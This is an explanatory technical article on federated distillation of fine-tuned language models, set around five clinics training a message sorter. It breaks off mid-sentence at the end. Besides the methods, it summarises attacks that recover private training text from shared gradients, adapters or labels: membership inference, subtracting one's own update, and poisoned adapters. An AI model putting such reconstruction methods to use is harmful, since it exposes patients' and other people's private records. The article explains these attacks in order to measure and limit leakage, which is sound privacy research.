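# Federated distillation of fine-tuned language models and what the shared labels reveal

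## Fine-tuning, distillation and learning across organisations

Federated distillation lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each organisation (a client) trains a model on its private records and uses it to label a set of texts that all parties hold, the public set. The client sends only these labels, not its records or its model, to a coordinator, the federator, which averages the labels from all clients and trains its own model on the result. Because the labels come from models trained on private records, they carry traces of those records. Whether the method protects privacy depends on how strong those traces are.

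Suppose five clinics want software that sorts each patient message into one of four classes: appointment, billing, symptoms or medication. No clinic has enough messages to train a good sorter alone, and none may share its messages with the others. The clinics all start from the same language model. Each one adapts its copy to its own past messages, which staff have already sorted, and then runs the adapted copy over the same 10,000 public health questions. A regional health authority acts as federator and ends up with one sorting model. One clinic runs a repeat-prescription service, so most of its messages concern medication. Researchers call such uneven data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". The survey *Federated Customization of Large Models* (Ye, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case as motivation, in which hospitals want to adapt a model to their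 clinical records but regulations forbid them to share those records.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers arranged in large matrices. Training adjusts them slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining does this on a very large, general body of text. Leading models have more than a trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an essay on fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

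Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and narrower dataset, such as one clinic's sorted messages. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the pretrained weights as $\Phi_0$ and the fine-tuned ones as $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where the change $\Delta\Phi$ contains as many numbers as $\Phi_0$. A model with 175 billion parameters therefore needs another 175 billion numbers for every task.

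Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. Only $B$ and $A$ change during training. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 8$, the frozen matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the two thin ones together have 65,536, or 256 times fewer. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

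These savings reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. Hu and colleagues trained only 0.3 million parameters for RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, and reached an average score of 87.2 on eight language-understanding tasks, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning. For GPT-3, the file of changes for one task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB, though the user still needs the 350 GB base model to run it. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a programmers' guide to the essay of the same name, LoRA uses about 67% as much compute as full fine-tuning and performs equally well if configured correctly.

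LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well but change a model's weights differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices whose singular value decompositions (a standard way of splitting a matrix into its main directions) have very different structure. A privacy measurement on a fully fine-tuned model may therefore not hold for a LoRA model with the same accuracy.

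### From scores to probabilities, and from teacher to student

To make a sorter out of a language model, a clinic can attach a small output layer with one output per class. For each message this layer produces four raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_4$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a patient writes that her chest has felt tight since she started the new tablets, and the logits are 2.0 for appointment, 0.5 for billing, 3.0 for symptoms and 1.0 for medication. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65, 20.09 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 31.84, gives the soft label: 0.23, 0.05, 0.63 and 0.09. A hard label would keep only the most probable class, "symptoms". Adding the same constant to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits contain slightly more information than soft labels. In some federated distillation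 systems the clients send logits, and in others they send soft labels.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the method. In its simplest form, the teacher produces a soft label for every example in a "transfer set", and the student trains on them. Both models divide their logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. At $T = 2$ the soft label above becomes 0.27, 0.13, 0.44 and 0.16. The order of the classes stays the same, but the classes below the top one get more probability, and their relative probabilities are the information that a hard label lacks.

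The training loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, where $q$ is the teacher's probabilities and $p$ the student's. On the patient's message at $T = 1$, an untrained student that gives every class a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. A student that matches the teacher exactly has a loss of 0.99, the minimum for that soft label. Where correct labels exist, Hinton and his co-authors found that adding a second cross-entropy term for them worked better. They multiplied the soft-label term by $T^2$ because its gradients (the directions and sizes of the weight changes that reduce the loss) shrink as $1/T^2$. The clinics' public questions have no correct labels, so the federator can train only on the clinics' answers.

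### Federated averaging and what leaks from it

There is a more direct way to cooperate, which is to share the models themselves. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it at Google for mobile phones and gave federated learning its name. In each round a server sends out the current model, every client trains a copy on its own data for a while, and the clients send their weights back. In its plainest form the server then takes the mean,

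$$\theta^{r+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i^{r},$$

and the next round starts from there. This is federated averaging. Compared with synchronising after every gradient step, it cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. With language models the clients usually exchange only adapters. Ye and colleagues cite a comparison in which federated LoRA needed 5% of the communication of federated full fine-tuning and reached similar accuracy.

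A model averaged over clients can still leak one client's private data to another, although many people assumed it would retain only what the clients' data have in common. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four clients fine-tune Llama models on the Enron emails over 60 rounds. The attacker was one of the clients, which received the averaged model each round. Given the first 80% of another client's email, the 13-billion-parameter model completed the rest almost word for word in 2.0% of cases by the last ten rounds, and the 1-billion-parameter model did so in 1.0%. The clients used each piece of data only once, which should discourage memorisation. Guo, Liu and colleagues also checked by hand the best 30% of the 8-billion-parameter model's completions after the final round, and found that it had correctly reproduced 44 of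 the 118 personal details in them (names, phone numbers, email addresses, dates, links). LoRA and added noise each reduced the leakage, but also left the model fitting its training data less well.

A server that sees each client's gradient can do far more. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack based on the fact that the gradient of an ordinary layer's weights is a linear combination of the inputs that passed through the layer in training. If the batch is small compared with the width of the layer, those inputs span only a low-dimensional subspace. To test a text, the server computes the layer's input for that text and measures its distance from the subspace. A distance near zero means that the text was almost certainly in the batch. With one round of gradients from one client, the attack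 separated training texts from others almost perfectly in most settings, on models from BERT to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Several older attacks did little better than guessing on the larger models.

A client can sometimes recover other clients' sentences verbatim even from the averaged update. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a curious client subtracts its own contribution from the average and searches for sentences whose gradients fit what remains. Each time the client confirms a sentence, it subtracts that sentence's gradient too, which exposes fainter ones. The method recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences exactly. However, the tests covered only models of 160 million to 6 billion parameters, recovery fell towards zero as the aggregate grew, and every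 level of added noise tested stopped exact recovery.

A malicious server can alter the model or adapter it sends to clients so that their updates leak training data. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, gave clients an adapter altered so that each training example updates its own neuron. They reconstructed 59% to 79% of the examples with high fidelity, even though the server saw only the sum of the clients' updates. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, recovered private data from LoRA gradients by poisoning the pretrained model that the clients download.

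A failed attack is probably weak evidence that the data is safe. Li and Li's *SOMP* (2026), designed to reconstruct text from aggregated gradients, recovered no complete sentence when Shrikanth and colleagues ran it in their client-side setting, where their own method succeeded. *TIGER* (2026) argues more generally that the failure of existing attacks may understate the real risk. The finding about noise deserves the same caution, since Deng and colleagues report that their membership test still works against strong noise defences.

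All these attacks use weights or gradients, and federated distillation shares neither. It also requires little communication. One clinic's soft labels for 10,000 questions are 40,000 numbers, about 160 kilobytes at four bytes each. The clinics need not use the same kind of model. The clinic example follows the procedure in *Federated One-Shot Learning with Data Privacy and Objective-Hiding* (Egger, Urbanke and Bitar, 2025), which gives another reason to share labels instead of weights. Neural networks are non-linear, so averaging several finished models may produce a useless one even when the clients' data are similar, whereas averaged labels remain meaningful.

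That argument is sound for models averaged once, at the end. Federated averaging largely avoids the problem by averaging often, and the clinics' models should drift apart less than models trained from scratch because they share a pretrained starting point. So for fine-tuned language models, reducing leakage seems the stronger reason to send labels. That reason holds only if labels leak less than the models would, and Egger and colleagues already treat each client's individual labels as sensitive.

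### The curious federator

Any claim about leakage depends on what the adversary can see and do. Throughout, the clients are honest, and the adversary is a federator that follows the agreed procedure but studies everything it receives (called "honest-but-curious" or "semi-honest" in the literature). It holds the public set and sees each client's label vectors separately, so it knows which clinic gave which answer to which question. It does not see private messages or clients' weights, and it does not choose the public texts.

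This is nearly the threat model of Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, but two differences affect how to read their results. The health authority is in a stronger position because it knows which pretrained model all five clinics started from, whereas their server does not know what kind of model the clients use. However, each clinic answers each question only once, while their server can combine logits collected on the same public data over many training rounds.

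Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, also let the server pick the public samples for each round. They still call it honest-but-curious, because such systems commonly leave this choice to the server. A federator that picks the texts can balance them across classes to estimate a client's class mix more accurately, and it could also include a text it suspects is in a clinic's files. Results under this assumption are therefore a rough upper limit on what a federator that does not pick the texts can do.

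Curious clients pose a different risk. In federated averaging every client receives the shared model each round, which both Guo and colleagues and Shrikanth and colleagues exploit. Many systems for federated distillation also return the averaged labels to the clients. In the clinic example the clinics receive nothing back, so a curious clinic learns about the others only if the authority later hands out the finished model. Egger and colleagues also worry that clients could learn the federator's objective, meaning the task for which it wants a model, so their protocol hides it.

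### Measuring what leaks

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This information alone can harm patients. If a clinic treats only addiction, for example, the presence of a patient's message in its files suggests that the patient has an addiction. An attack usually computes a score for each candidate record, such as the model's confidence in the correct class, and classifies the record as a member if the score passes a threshold.

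Researchers summarise such attacks with three measures. The AUC (area under the curve that plots true accusations against false ones) equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the member scores higher in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

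Balanced accuracy is the average, at one fixed threshold, of the share of members and the share of non-members that an attack classifies correctly. An attack that correctly classifies 600 of 1,000 members and 600 of 1,000 non-members has a balanced accuracy of 0.60, which makes the attack seem harmless.

The third measure, the true-positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), often corrects that impression. It is the share of members the attack identifies when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags only 10 of the 1,000 non-members. If it identifies 120 of the 1,000 members, the TPR is 12%, twelve times what guessing would achieve, and those 120 patients are badly exposed whatever the attack's average accuracy. Another attack with the same balanced accuracy might identify only 10. The measure needs a large test. Deng and colleagues tested 100 members and 100 non-members per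 setting, so a single false positive already amounts to a 1% FPR.

A good score on this measure does not make every accusation reliable. Suppose the health authority checks 10,000 candidate messages, of which 100 come from a clinic's files. At the rates just given, the attack flags 12 of the clinic's messages and 99 others, so about one accusation in nine is right.

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the other end. It is a property of the procedure that produces the output, here everything from a clinic's messages to its labels, and it limits every possible attack at once, including those that nobody has invented yet. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $S$,

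$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Suppose the clinic's labels would show some telltale pattern with probability 10% without one patient's message. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including the message can raise that probability to at most 11%, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ to at most 27%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is almost 3,000, so the inequality gives no useful upper limit. The same inequality also limits membership inference. At $\varepsilon = 1$, no attack can have a TPR above 2.7% at 1% FPR. Practical versions usually add a small allowance $\delta$ to the right-hand side (Guo and colleagues set it to 0.00001).

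Differential privacy requires randomness, generally in the form of noise, which reduces accuracy. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the clinic counts each message as a record, a patient who wrote ten messages has a weaker guarantee of $10\varepsilon$ for all ten together.

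## How a client turns private fine-tuning into labels on public text

In the basic procedure, the health authority receives only one table of numbers from each clinic, with a row for each public question and a column for each class. What the table can reveal depends on how the clinic produced the numbers and how precisely it recorded them.

### The client's steps

Each clinic starts with the base model and the public set, which all parties hold. The public set is a list of texts $x_1, \dots, x_s$ in an agreed order, because a clinic later sends only its answers and the federator matches them to the texts by position. The public texts should resemble the private ones. Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues (2023), in *Little is Enough*, tested how much this matters for image classifiers. Their clients held private photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. The clients'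 models classified 77% of test images correctly when the public images also came from CIFAR-10, and 65% when they came from CIFAR-100, which shares no class with it. So a badly matched public set lowers accuracy, but the method still works, at least for images.

Client $i$ then fine-tunes its copy of the base model, fully or with LoRA, on its private messages, producing a model that Egger and colleagues call $w_i$. Only this step uses private data, so the labels can reveal information about a patient's message only through that message's effect on $w_i$.

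Next the clinic runs $w_i$ on every public text without training it further. For each text $x$ the model returns a label vector

$$y_i(x) = \big(y_{i,1}(x), \dots, y_{i,c}(x)\big),$$

whose length $c$ is the number of classes, here four. This takes one pass through the model per text, which is cheap compared with training. Finally the clinic encodes the vectors and sends them. If it spends $b$ bits on each entry, the message takes $s \times c \times b$ bits. The size of the model does not enter into it.

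Some systems require more work from the client. The protocol by Egger and colleagues hides the federator's task among other candidates, and a client trains a separate model and fills in a separate table for every candidate task assigned to it. With ten tasks, a clinic's work and its message would both grow tenfold. This protocol collects the labels only once, but most other systems work in rounds. In *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2025), each client trains on its private data, applies the softmax to its outputs on the public set and uploads the result. The server returns the combined soft labels, the clients train on those as well, and the next round begins. Each round adds another message and gives the server a new set of labels from a model that has changed since the previous round.

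In the method of Kovalchuk and colleagues, each client uploads a Gaussian mixture (a statistical summary of where data points tend to lie) along with its labels. The client fits the mixture on its own calibration set, and the server uses it to give less weight to the client's labels on texts unlike its own data. Findings about what labels reveal do not cover this extra upload.

### Where the procedure came from

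The name "federated distillation" comes from *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2018), a paper on training large models on phones over slow wireless links. The paper starts from co-distillation, in which each device trains on its own data and also learns to match the average output of the other devices. These outputs are comparable only if all devices compute them on the same inputs, but here the inputs were private.

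Jeong and colleagues solved this without any public data. Each device held images of handwritten digits. It averaged its model's output vectors over all its images of the same digit and sent one average per digit. Each average had ten numbers, so a device uploaded 100 numbers a round, compared with 1,199,648 weights for federated averaging. With ten devices and unevenly distributed data, the method reached 75% accuracy, compared with 91% for federated averaging. Adding a shared image generator raised accuracy to 86%, but the generator's weights then made up almost all the traffic and reduced the saving from a factor of about 12,000 to about 26. The devices also had to upload a few private images to train the generator, although the method was meant to keep data private.

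*FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) instead took the common inputs from a public dataset. The method was meant for participants such as hospitals and companies that each design their own model and do not want to disclose it. In the experiments, ten participants each trained a different image network, first on public images with correct labels and then on their own few private images. In every round, each participant sent the server its logits for 5,000 randomly chosen public images, and the server returned the average. The participants' accuracy rose by an average of 20% over what they could reach alone, ending a few percent below what they would have reached by pooling all the private data.

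The clinic procedure keeps FedMD's public set but not its correct labels. Losing the labels may not matter much. When Abourayya and colleagues reran one of FedMD's image tasks, a method that ignores the public labels scored 51% and FedMD scored 50%.

### Labels over a few classes

A clinic can record an answer in more than one way. Suppose a public question gets the same scores as the message about a tight chest and new tablets. Its logits for appointment, billing, symptoms and medication are 2.0, 0.5, 3.0 and 1.0, and its soft label is 0.23, 0.05, 0.63 and 0.09.

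The clinic could send either the logits or the soft label, and the choice makes almost no difference to the federator. Taking the logarithm of a soft label recovers the logits up to a constant that doesn't affect the next softmax, so the federator can still apply any distillation temperature. Li and Wang sent logits and didn't expect the choice to have a large effect.

The clinic could also round the soft label. With one byte per entry, it would write 59, 13, 161 and 22 out of 255, which changes no probability by more than 0.002. With two bits per entry, each entry can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the label becomes 1/3, 0, 2/3 and 0. This removes the small probability for medication, and with it the hint that the tablets matter. Egger and colleagues round for a different reason. Their protocol adds the clients' labels as whole numbers that wrap around at $q$. With $n$ clients, each entry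 is limited to about $q/n$ different values so that the sum cannot wrap around and become useless.

The coarsest choice is a hard label, such as "symptoms", which takes two bits when there are four classes. This may well be enough for a task like sorting messages. With hard labels, clients also don't need neural networks, since any program that outputs a class can take part. Abourayya and colleagues trained decision trees, random forests and other non-neural models this way, and mixed several types in one group.

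The table below gives the size of one message for 10,000 public texts. The full model has 7 billion parameters. The adapter uses rank-8 LoRA on two 4096-by-4096 matrices in each of 32 layers, which comes to about 4.2 million parameters. The sizes of these two messages don't depend on the public texts.

| What the client sends | Size |
|---|---|
| Hard labels, four classes | 2.5 KB |
| Soft labels, four classes, 1 byte per entry | 40 KB |
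| Soft labels or logits, four classes, 4 bytes per entry | 160 KB |
| LoRA adapter, 16 bits per number | 8.4 MB |
| Next-token distribution at one position per text (32,000 tokens, 2 bytes each) | 640 MB |
| The full model, 16 bits per number | 14 GB |
| Next-token distribution at all 256 positions per text | 164 GB |

For the clinics, even unrounded soft labels are about 50 times smaller than the adapter. This advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows, and at about 210 classes the two would be the same size.

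These figures count only what the client sends. The clinics still have to download the 14 GB base model once, whatever they send back.

In an experiment by Abourayya and colleagues on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, clients sent hard labels for 10,000 images, about 12.2 KB a round. Federated averaging reached nearly the same accuracy but sent an image network of 669,706 parameters, about 2.6 MB, or 214 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the set-up. They used ten bits for each label, one per class, which suits the noise they add in the private version of their method. Four bits are enough to name one class in ten and would raise the ratio to more than 500. But their main accuracy comparison for FashionMNIST used 50,000 public images, whose labels take 62.5 KB, and this lowers the ratio to 43.

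The size difference between labels and weights is much larger for a language model. Abourayya and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Ten clients held 145 reviews each and labelled 150 public ones, so each client's hard labels fit into 19 bytes, while the model takes about 500 MB. Clients that shared labels reached 73% accuracy, against 59% with federated averaging. Both figures are poor for this task, and the test set had only 150 reviews. A larger trial on Twitter messages, with 35,000 public texts, gave a smaller gap, 65% against 61%. These results suggest that hard labels can work for fine-tuning language models, but they are weak evidence that sharing labels works better than sharing weights.

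### Labels over a whole vocabulary

Suppose the health authority wants a model that drafts replies to patients. A label with four entries is not enough, because the federator has to learn which word comes next. The natural label is the model's probability for every token in its vocabulary, at every position in the text. With 32,000 tokens, 256 positions per text and 2 bytes per entry, the labels for 10,000 texts take up about 164 GB. That is nearly twelve times the size of the full model and almost 20,000 times the size of the adapter, so federated distillation loses the saving that motivated it.

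A client can avoid this by sending hard labels here too, giving only the most probable token at each position. These take 15 bits per position, or 4.8 MB in all, which is less than the adapter. But they leave out the alternatives, and in ordinary prose several next words are often about equally good.

Another way is to label fewer positions. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, collect one next-token distribution per public text instead of one per position. Four clients fine-tuned GPT-2 on separate parts of a Wikipedia corpus for five rounds, each labelling 2,048 public texts per round. Even so, with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 4 bytes per entry, each message from a client took 393 MiB, compared with about 475 MiB for the whole of GPT-2.

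So Dubey and Huo compress the logits using two facts. The first is that adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the resulting probabilities, so the client can start by shifting each vector until its largest and smallest entries are equally far from zero. The patient's logits above become 0.25, −1.25, 1.25 and −0.75. This makes the best use of a fixed range of values, and the client doesn't need to send the size of the shift.

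The other fact is that the federator averages over clients, so rounding errors do little harm if they cancel. Ordinary rounding works against this. Suppose the client has two bits per entry and can send only −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. Five clients with the same entry of 0.25 all round it to 0.5, and the average is off by 0.25 too. In Dubey and Huo's scheme each client first adds a random offset, which the federator can reproduce from a shared random stream and subtract again. A client with offset 0.3 rounds 0.55 to 0.5, and the federator recovers 0.2. One with offset −0.1 rounds 0.15 to 0.5, and the federator recovers 0.6. The errors now differ between clients and average to zero. For $n$ clients, $b$ bits and a range from $-L$ to $L$ that holds all the shifted logits, Dubey and Huo prove that compression raises the expected log-loss of the averaged prediction by at most

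$$\frac{L^2}{6n(2^b-1)^2}.$$

The vocabulary size does not appear in the bound, which shrinks by more than a factor of four with each extra bit. With four clients and $L = 40$, the bound is 0.30 at 4 bits and 0.001 at 8 bits.

In practice 4 bits did better than the bound suggests. Dubey and Huo measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Over ten runs the federator's model reached 43.5 with 4-bit logits and 44.0 with full-precision ones, a difference within the noise. Rounding the raw logits to 8 bits, without the shift or the offset, gave a perplexity of 59, about the same as GPT-2 before any of this training. Rounding probabilities to one byte each was harmless with four classes, but here rounding them to 4 bits leaves at most 15 of the 50,257 tokens with a probability above zero, and the perplexity was 74.

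Unlike the noise used in differential privacy, the random offsets hide nothing from a curious federator, which knows each offset and subtracts it. Dubey and Huo do not claim differential privacy for the method.

If the clients share one architecture, the same experiments show that sending LoRA adapters works better than sending logits. Clients that sent adapters uploaded 22.5 MiB over all clients and rounds, and the resulting model reached a perplexity between 32 and 35. Clients that sent full-precision logits uploaded 7.7 GiB, about 350 times as much, and the perplexity was 43.6. Even 4-bit logits came to almost 1 GiB. Over the slowest satellite link that Dubey and Huo consider, at 352 kilobits per second, one client's 8-bit logits for a single round take 39 minutes to upload, while an adapter would take less than half a minute.

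Token-level labels can still make sense in two cases. The first is when the adapter would be large, because adapters grow with the model and the rank, while labels do not. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, 8-bit labels on 2,048 texts take about 66 MB, the same as an adapter at rank 64. The second is when the clients' models differ. Dubey and Huo trained one GPT-2 student from two GPT-2 clients and two GPT-Neo clients, whose weights can't sensibly be averaged, and reduced its perplexity from 59 to 48. The models must still share a tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise entry 500 in one client's vector refers to a different token than entry 500 in another's. Clients that only sort messages into agreed classes don't need a shared tokenizer.

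A third reason would be privacy, if token-level labels leaked less than adapters. A comparison of size and accuracy cannot settle that.

### Fewer scores, or activations instead

*Communication-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning over Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the message further by having each client send only its $k$ highest logits for a text, together with their positions. The client sets $k$ by dividing the number of bits it can transmit in the time allowed by the number needed for one logit and its position. It also sends an eight-entry vector from inside the model, the output of the LoRA matrix $A$.

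The experiments used Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank in 77 classes, with small GPT-2 models at the clients and a large one at the server. The system needed 16.6 MB of traffic to reach 70% accuracy, compared with 763.1 MB when the clients sent all 77 logits. Much of that gap comes from the number of rounds. At 4 bytes per entry, ten clients labelling 2,000 texts with all 77 logits send about 6 MB a round, so 763 MB corresponds to more than 120 rounds. With unevenly distributed data, the clients that sent everything ended at about 70% accuracy and those that sent a selection at 85%. Sending more information should not make the result worse, so the difference probably comes from how the server combines the logits, along with the extra vector, rather than from message size. Compared with an equally selective baseline that fills the missing logits with zeros, the system saves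 about half the traffic.

*FLoKD* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sends no logits. GPT-2 has 12 blocks, each with its own LoRA adapter. For every public text, the client averages the output of each block's $A$ over the tokens, which gives a vector of length $r$, the rank. It then estimates how much the loss on the public texts would change without each block's contribution, and sends only the vectors from the most important blocks. The federator trains its own model until its vectors point in the same directions. Sending $K$ blocks for $s$ texts at $b$ bits per entry takes $s \times K \times r \times b$ bits. For 10,000 texts, three blocks at rank 8 and 4 bytes per entry take 960 KB, however long the texts are.

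In experiments on Wikipedia text, FLoKD reached a perplexity of about 25, compared with about 27 for averaging full adapters and about 38 for sending the top logits. It also needed less than half the traffic of adapter averaging to reach a given perplexity. Sending three blocks worked better than sending all twelve.

The comparison under tight bandwidth limits, which ran from 0.05 to 2.15 MB a round, is less informative than it looks. If the 1,000 public texts fill the 512-token maximum, sending one logit and its position for every token takes about 2 MB, so the top-logit method could not do this at most of these limits. The absolute sizes are also uncertain. The formula gives 64 KB for one block over 2,000 texts at 4 bytes per entry, whereas Zhang and colleagues put one block over their whole public set at about 0.5 MB.

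FLoKD has two ways of choosing public texts, and one of them raises a privacy problem that sharing labels does not. Each client uploads a list of the most frequent tokens in its private data, which for the clinic with the repeat-prescription service could include drug names. The other way ranks the texts by the federator's own loss and requires nothing from the clients, so a cautious group could use that one.

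The activations are the harder problem because they reveal almost as much as the weights would. All clients must use the same base model, which the federator also has. In the first block, the adapted layer receives the same input as in the base model, so the federator can compute that input. Each vector the client sends for this block is that input multiplied by the client's matrix $A$. GPT-2's inputs have 768 entries, so 768 public texts with linearly independent inputs are enough to solve for $A$. A client that sends the first block's activations for 1,000 texts has in effect sent $A$, which is half of that block's adapter.

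## Averaging the labels and training the federator's model

The health authority now has a table of labels from each of the five clinics. It combines the five answers to each public question, usually by averaging them, and trains its own model on the result.

### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both compute the same function. Suppose one network takes a number $x$, computes $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$, and outputs $h_1 + h_2$, which is the absolute value of $x$. A second network swaps the two units, so that $h_1 = \max(0, -x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x)$, and gives the same output. The weights on $x$ are 1 and −1 in the first network and −1 and 1 in the second, so both average to 0, and the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Averaging the two networks' outputs still gives the correct answer. Networks that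 start from different random weights usually end up with their features in different units, and a large network has vastly more ways to order its units than this one.

Averaging outputs avoids the problem, because "0.7 for appointment" means the same thing whichever units produced it. The average can also be more accurate than the individual clients if their mistakes differ. If five clients each pick the right class for 75% of the texts and err independently, the majority is right for about 90% of them, but if all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right for only 75%.

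When a model's logits are a linear function of its weights, the two methods give the same result, because the average of the clients' logits equals the logits of the averaged weights. Dubey and Huo use this case for their theory. With $K$ clients that each hold $n$ records from the same source, the averaged model is about as accurate as one trained on all $Kn$ records together. If the clients' sources differ from the population that the federator cares about, the loss rises by up to the average size of that difference. Adding clients doesn't reduce this increase if their sources all differ in the same direction.

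Fine-tuned copies of one language model are not linear, but they start from the same weights and change only slightly, so their units still correspond and averaging their weights works very well. In Dubey and Huo's GPT-2 experiments, averaging the clients' full weights gave a perplexity of 30.8, far better than the 43.6 of the student trained on averaged logits. They also tested FedDF, a 2020 method in which the clients upload whole models and the server averages the weights, then distils the clients' averaged predictions into the result. FedDF reached 35.3, so the distillation step undid part of the gain from weight averaging.

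A likely reason is that the labels contain little information. In each round, the four clients together trained on about two million private tokens, while the student trained on 2,048 next-token distributions, or about one for every thousand private tokens.

For text classification, the evidence favours sharing labels but is thinner. In the GPT-2 trials by Abourayya and colleagues, clients that shared hard labels beat weight averaging by 14 percentage points on film reviews and by four on Twitter messages. But the weight-averaged model classified only 59% of the reviews correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. That suggests a problem with its settings or with the 145 reviews per client, so the 14-point gap is hard to interpret. The four-point gap on Twitter, measured on 1,000 test messages, is about twice its standard error. Abourayya and colleagues give no GPT-2 result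 for a client that trains alone, so the trials don't show how much cooperation added. They attribute the advantage of labels to the pretrained model already giving good labels in the first round, which may well be right.

### One public text, from five answers to one update

Suppose one of the public questions is "Can someone see me this week about a rash that keeps coming back?" The third clinic files such messages under symptoms, and the other four file them under appointment. The table gives the clinics' soft labels for this question and the results of combining them under different rules.

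| | Appointment | Billing | Symptoms | Medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Clinic 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Clinic 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Clinic 4 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Clinic 5 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Average of probabilities** | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Average of logits | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Average by size (clinic 3 holds 60% of the data) | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
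| Average sharpened at $T = 0.5$ | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average is

$$\bar y(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i(x).$$

Many systems average the logits instead and apply the softmax afterwards. This amounts to multiplying the five probabilities for each class, taking the fifth root, and rescaling so that the classes add up to 1. The result hardly changes here, but it can change a great deal if one client gives a class a probability near zero. Suppose clinic 3 had given appointment a probability of 0.0001 and symptoms 0.7999. Averaging probabilities would still put appointment ahead, by 0.50 to 0.30, but averaging logits would put symptoms ahead, by 0.42 to 0.21, so clinic 3 alone would have changed the result. A client that has never seen a class tends to give it a tiny probability, so averaging probabilities is safer when the clients' data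 are uneven.

The federator then trains its student. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the averaged label and the student's probabilities $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar y \,\|\, p) = \sum_j \bar y_j \log \frac{\bar y_j}{p_j}.$$

The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of $\bar y$, which measures how evenly the label spreads its probability. The entropy doesn't depend on the student's weights, so both losses have the same gradient. The KL divergence is easier to interpret because it is zero when the student matches the label. For the rash question, a student that gives every class 0.25 has a cross-entropy of 1.39, made up of 1.16 from the entropy of the averaged label and 0.23 from the KL divergence.

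The gradient with respect to the student's logits is $p - \bar y$. A step of size 1 on the logits therefore raises appointment by 0.27 and symptoms by 0.03, lowers billing and medication by 0.15 each, and reduces the KL divergence from 0.23 to 0.13. Under the majority vote, the same step would raise appointment by 0.75 and lower the other three by 0.25 each. The soft label thus trains the student to connect a rash question with symptoms, while the vote would weaken that connection. In practice, the update changes weights that all 10,000 questions share, so the logits for any one question won't change by exactly these amounts.

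Averaging probabilities has another convenient property:

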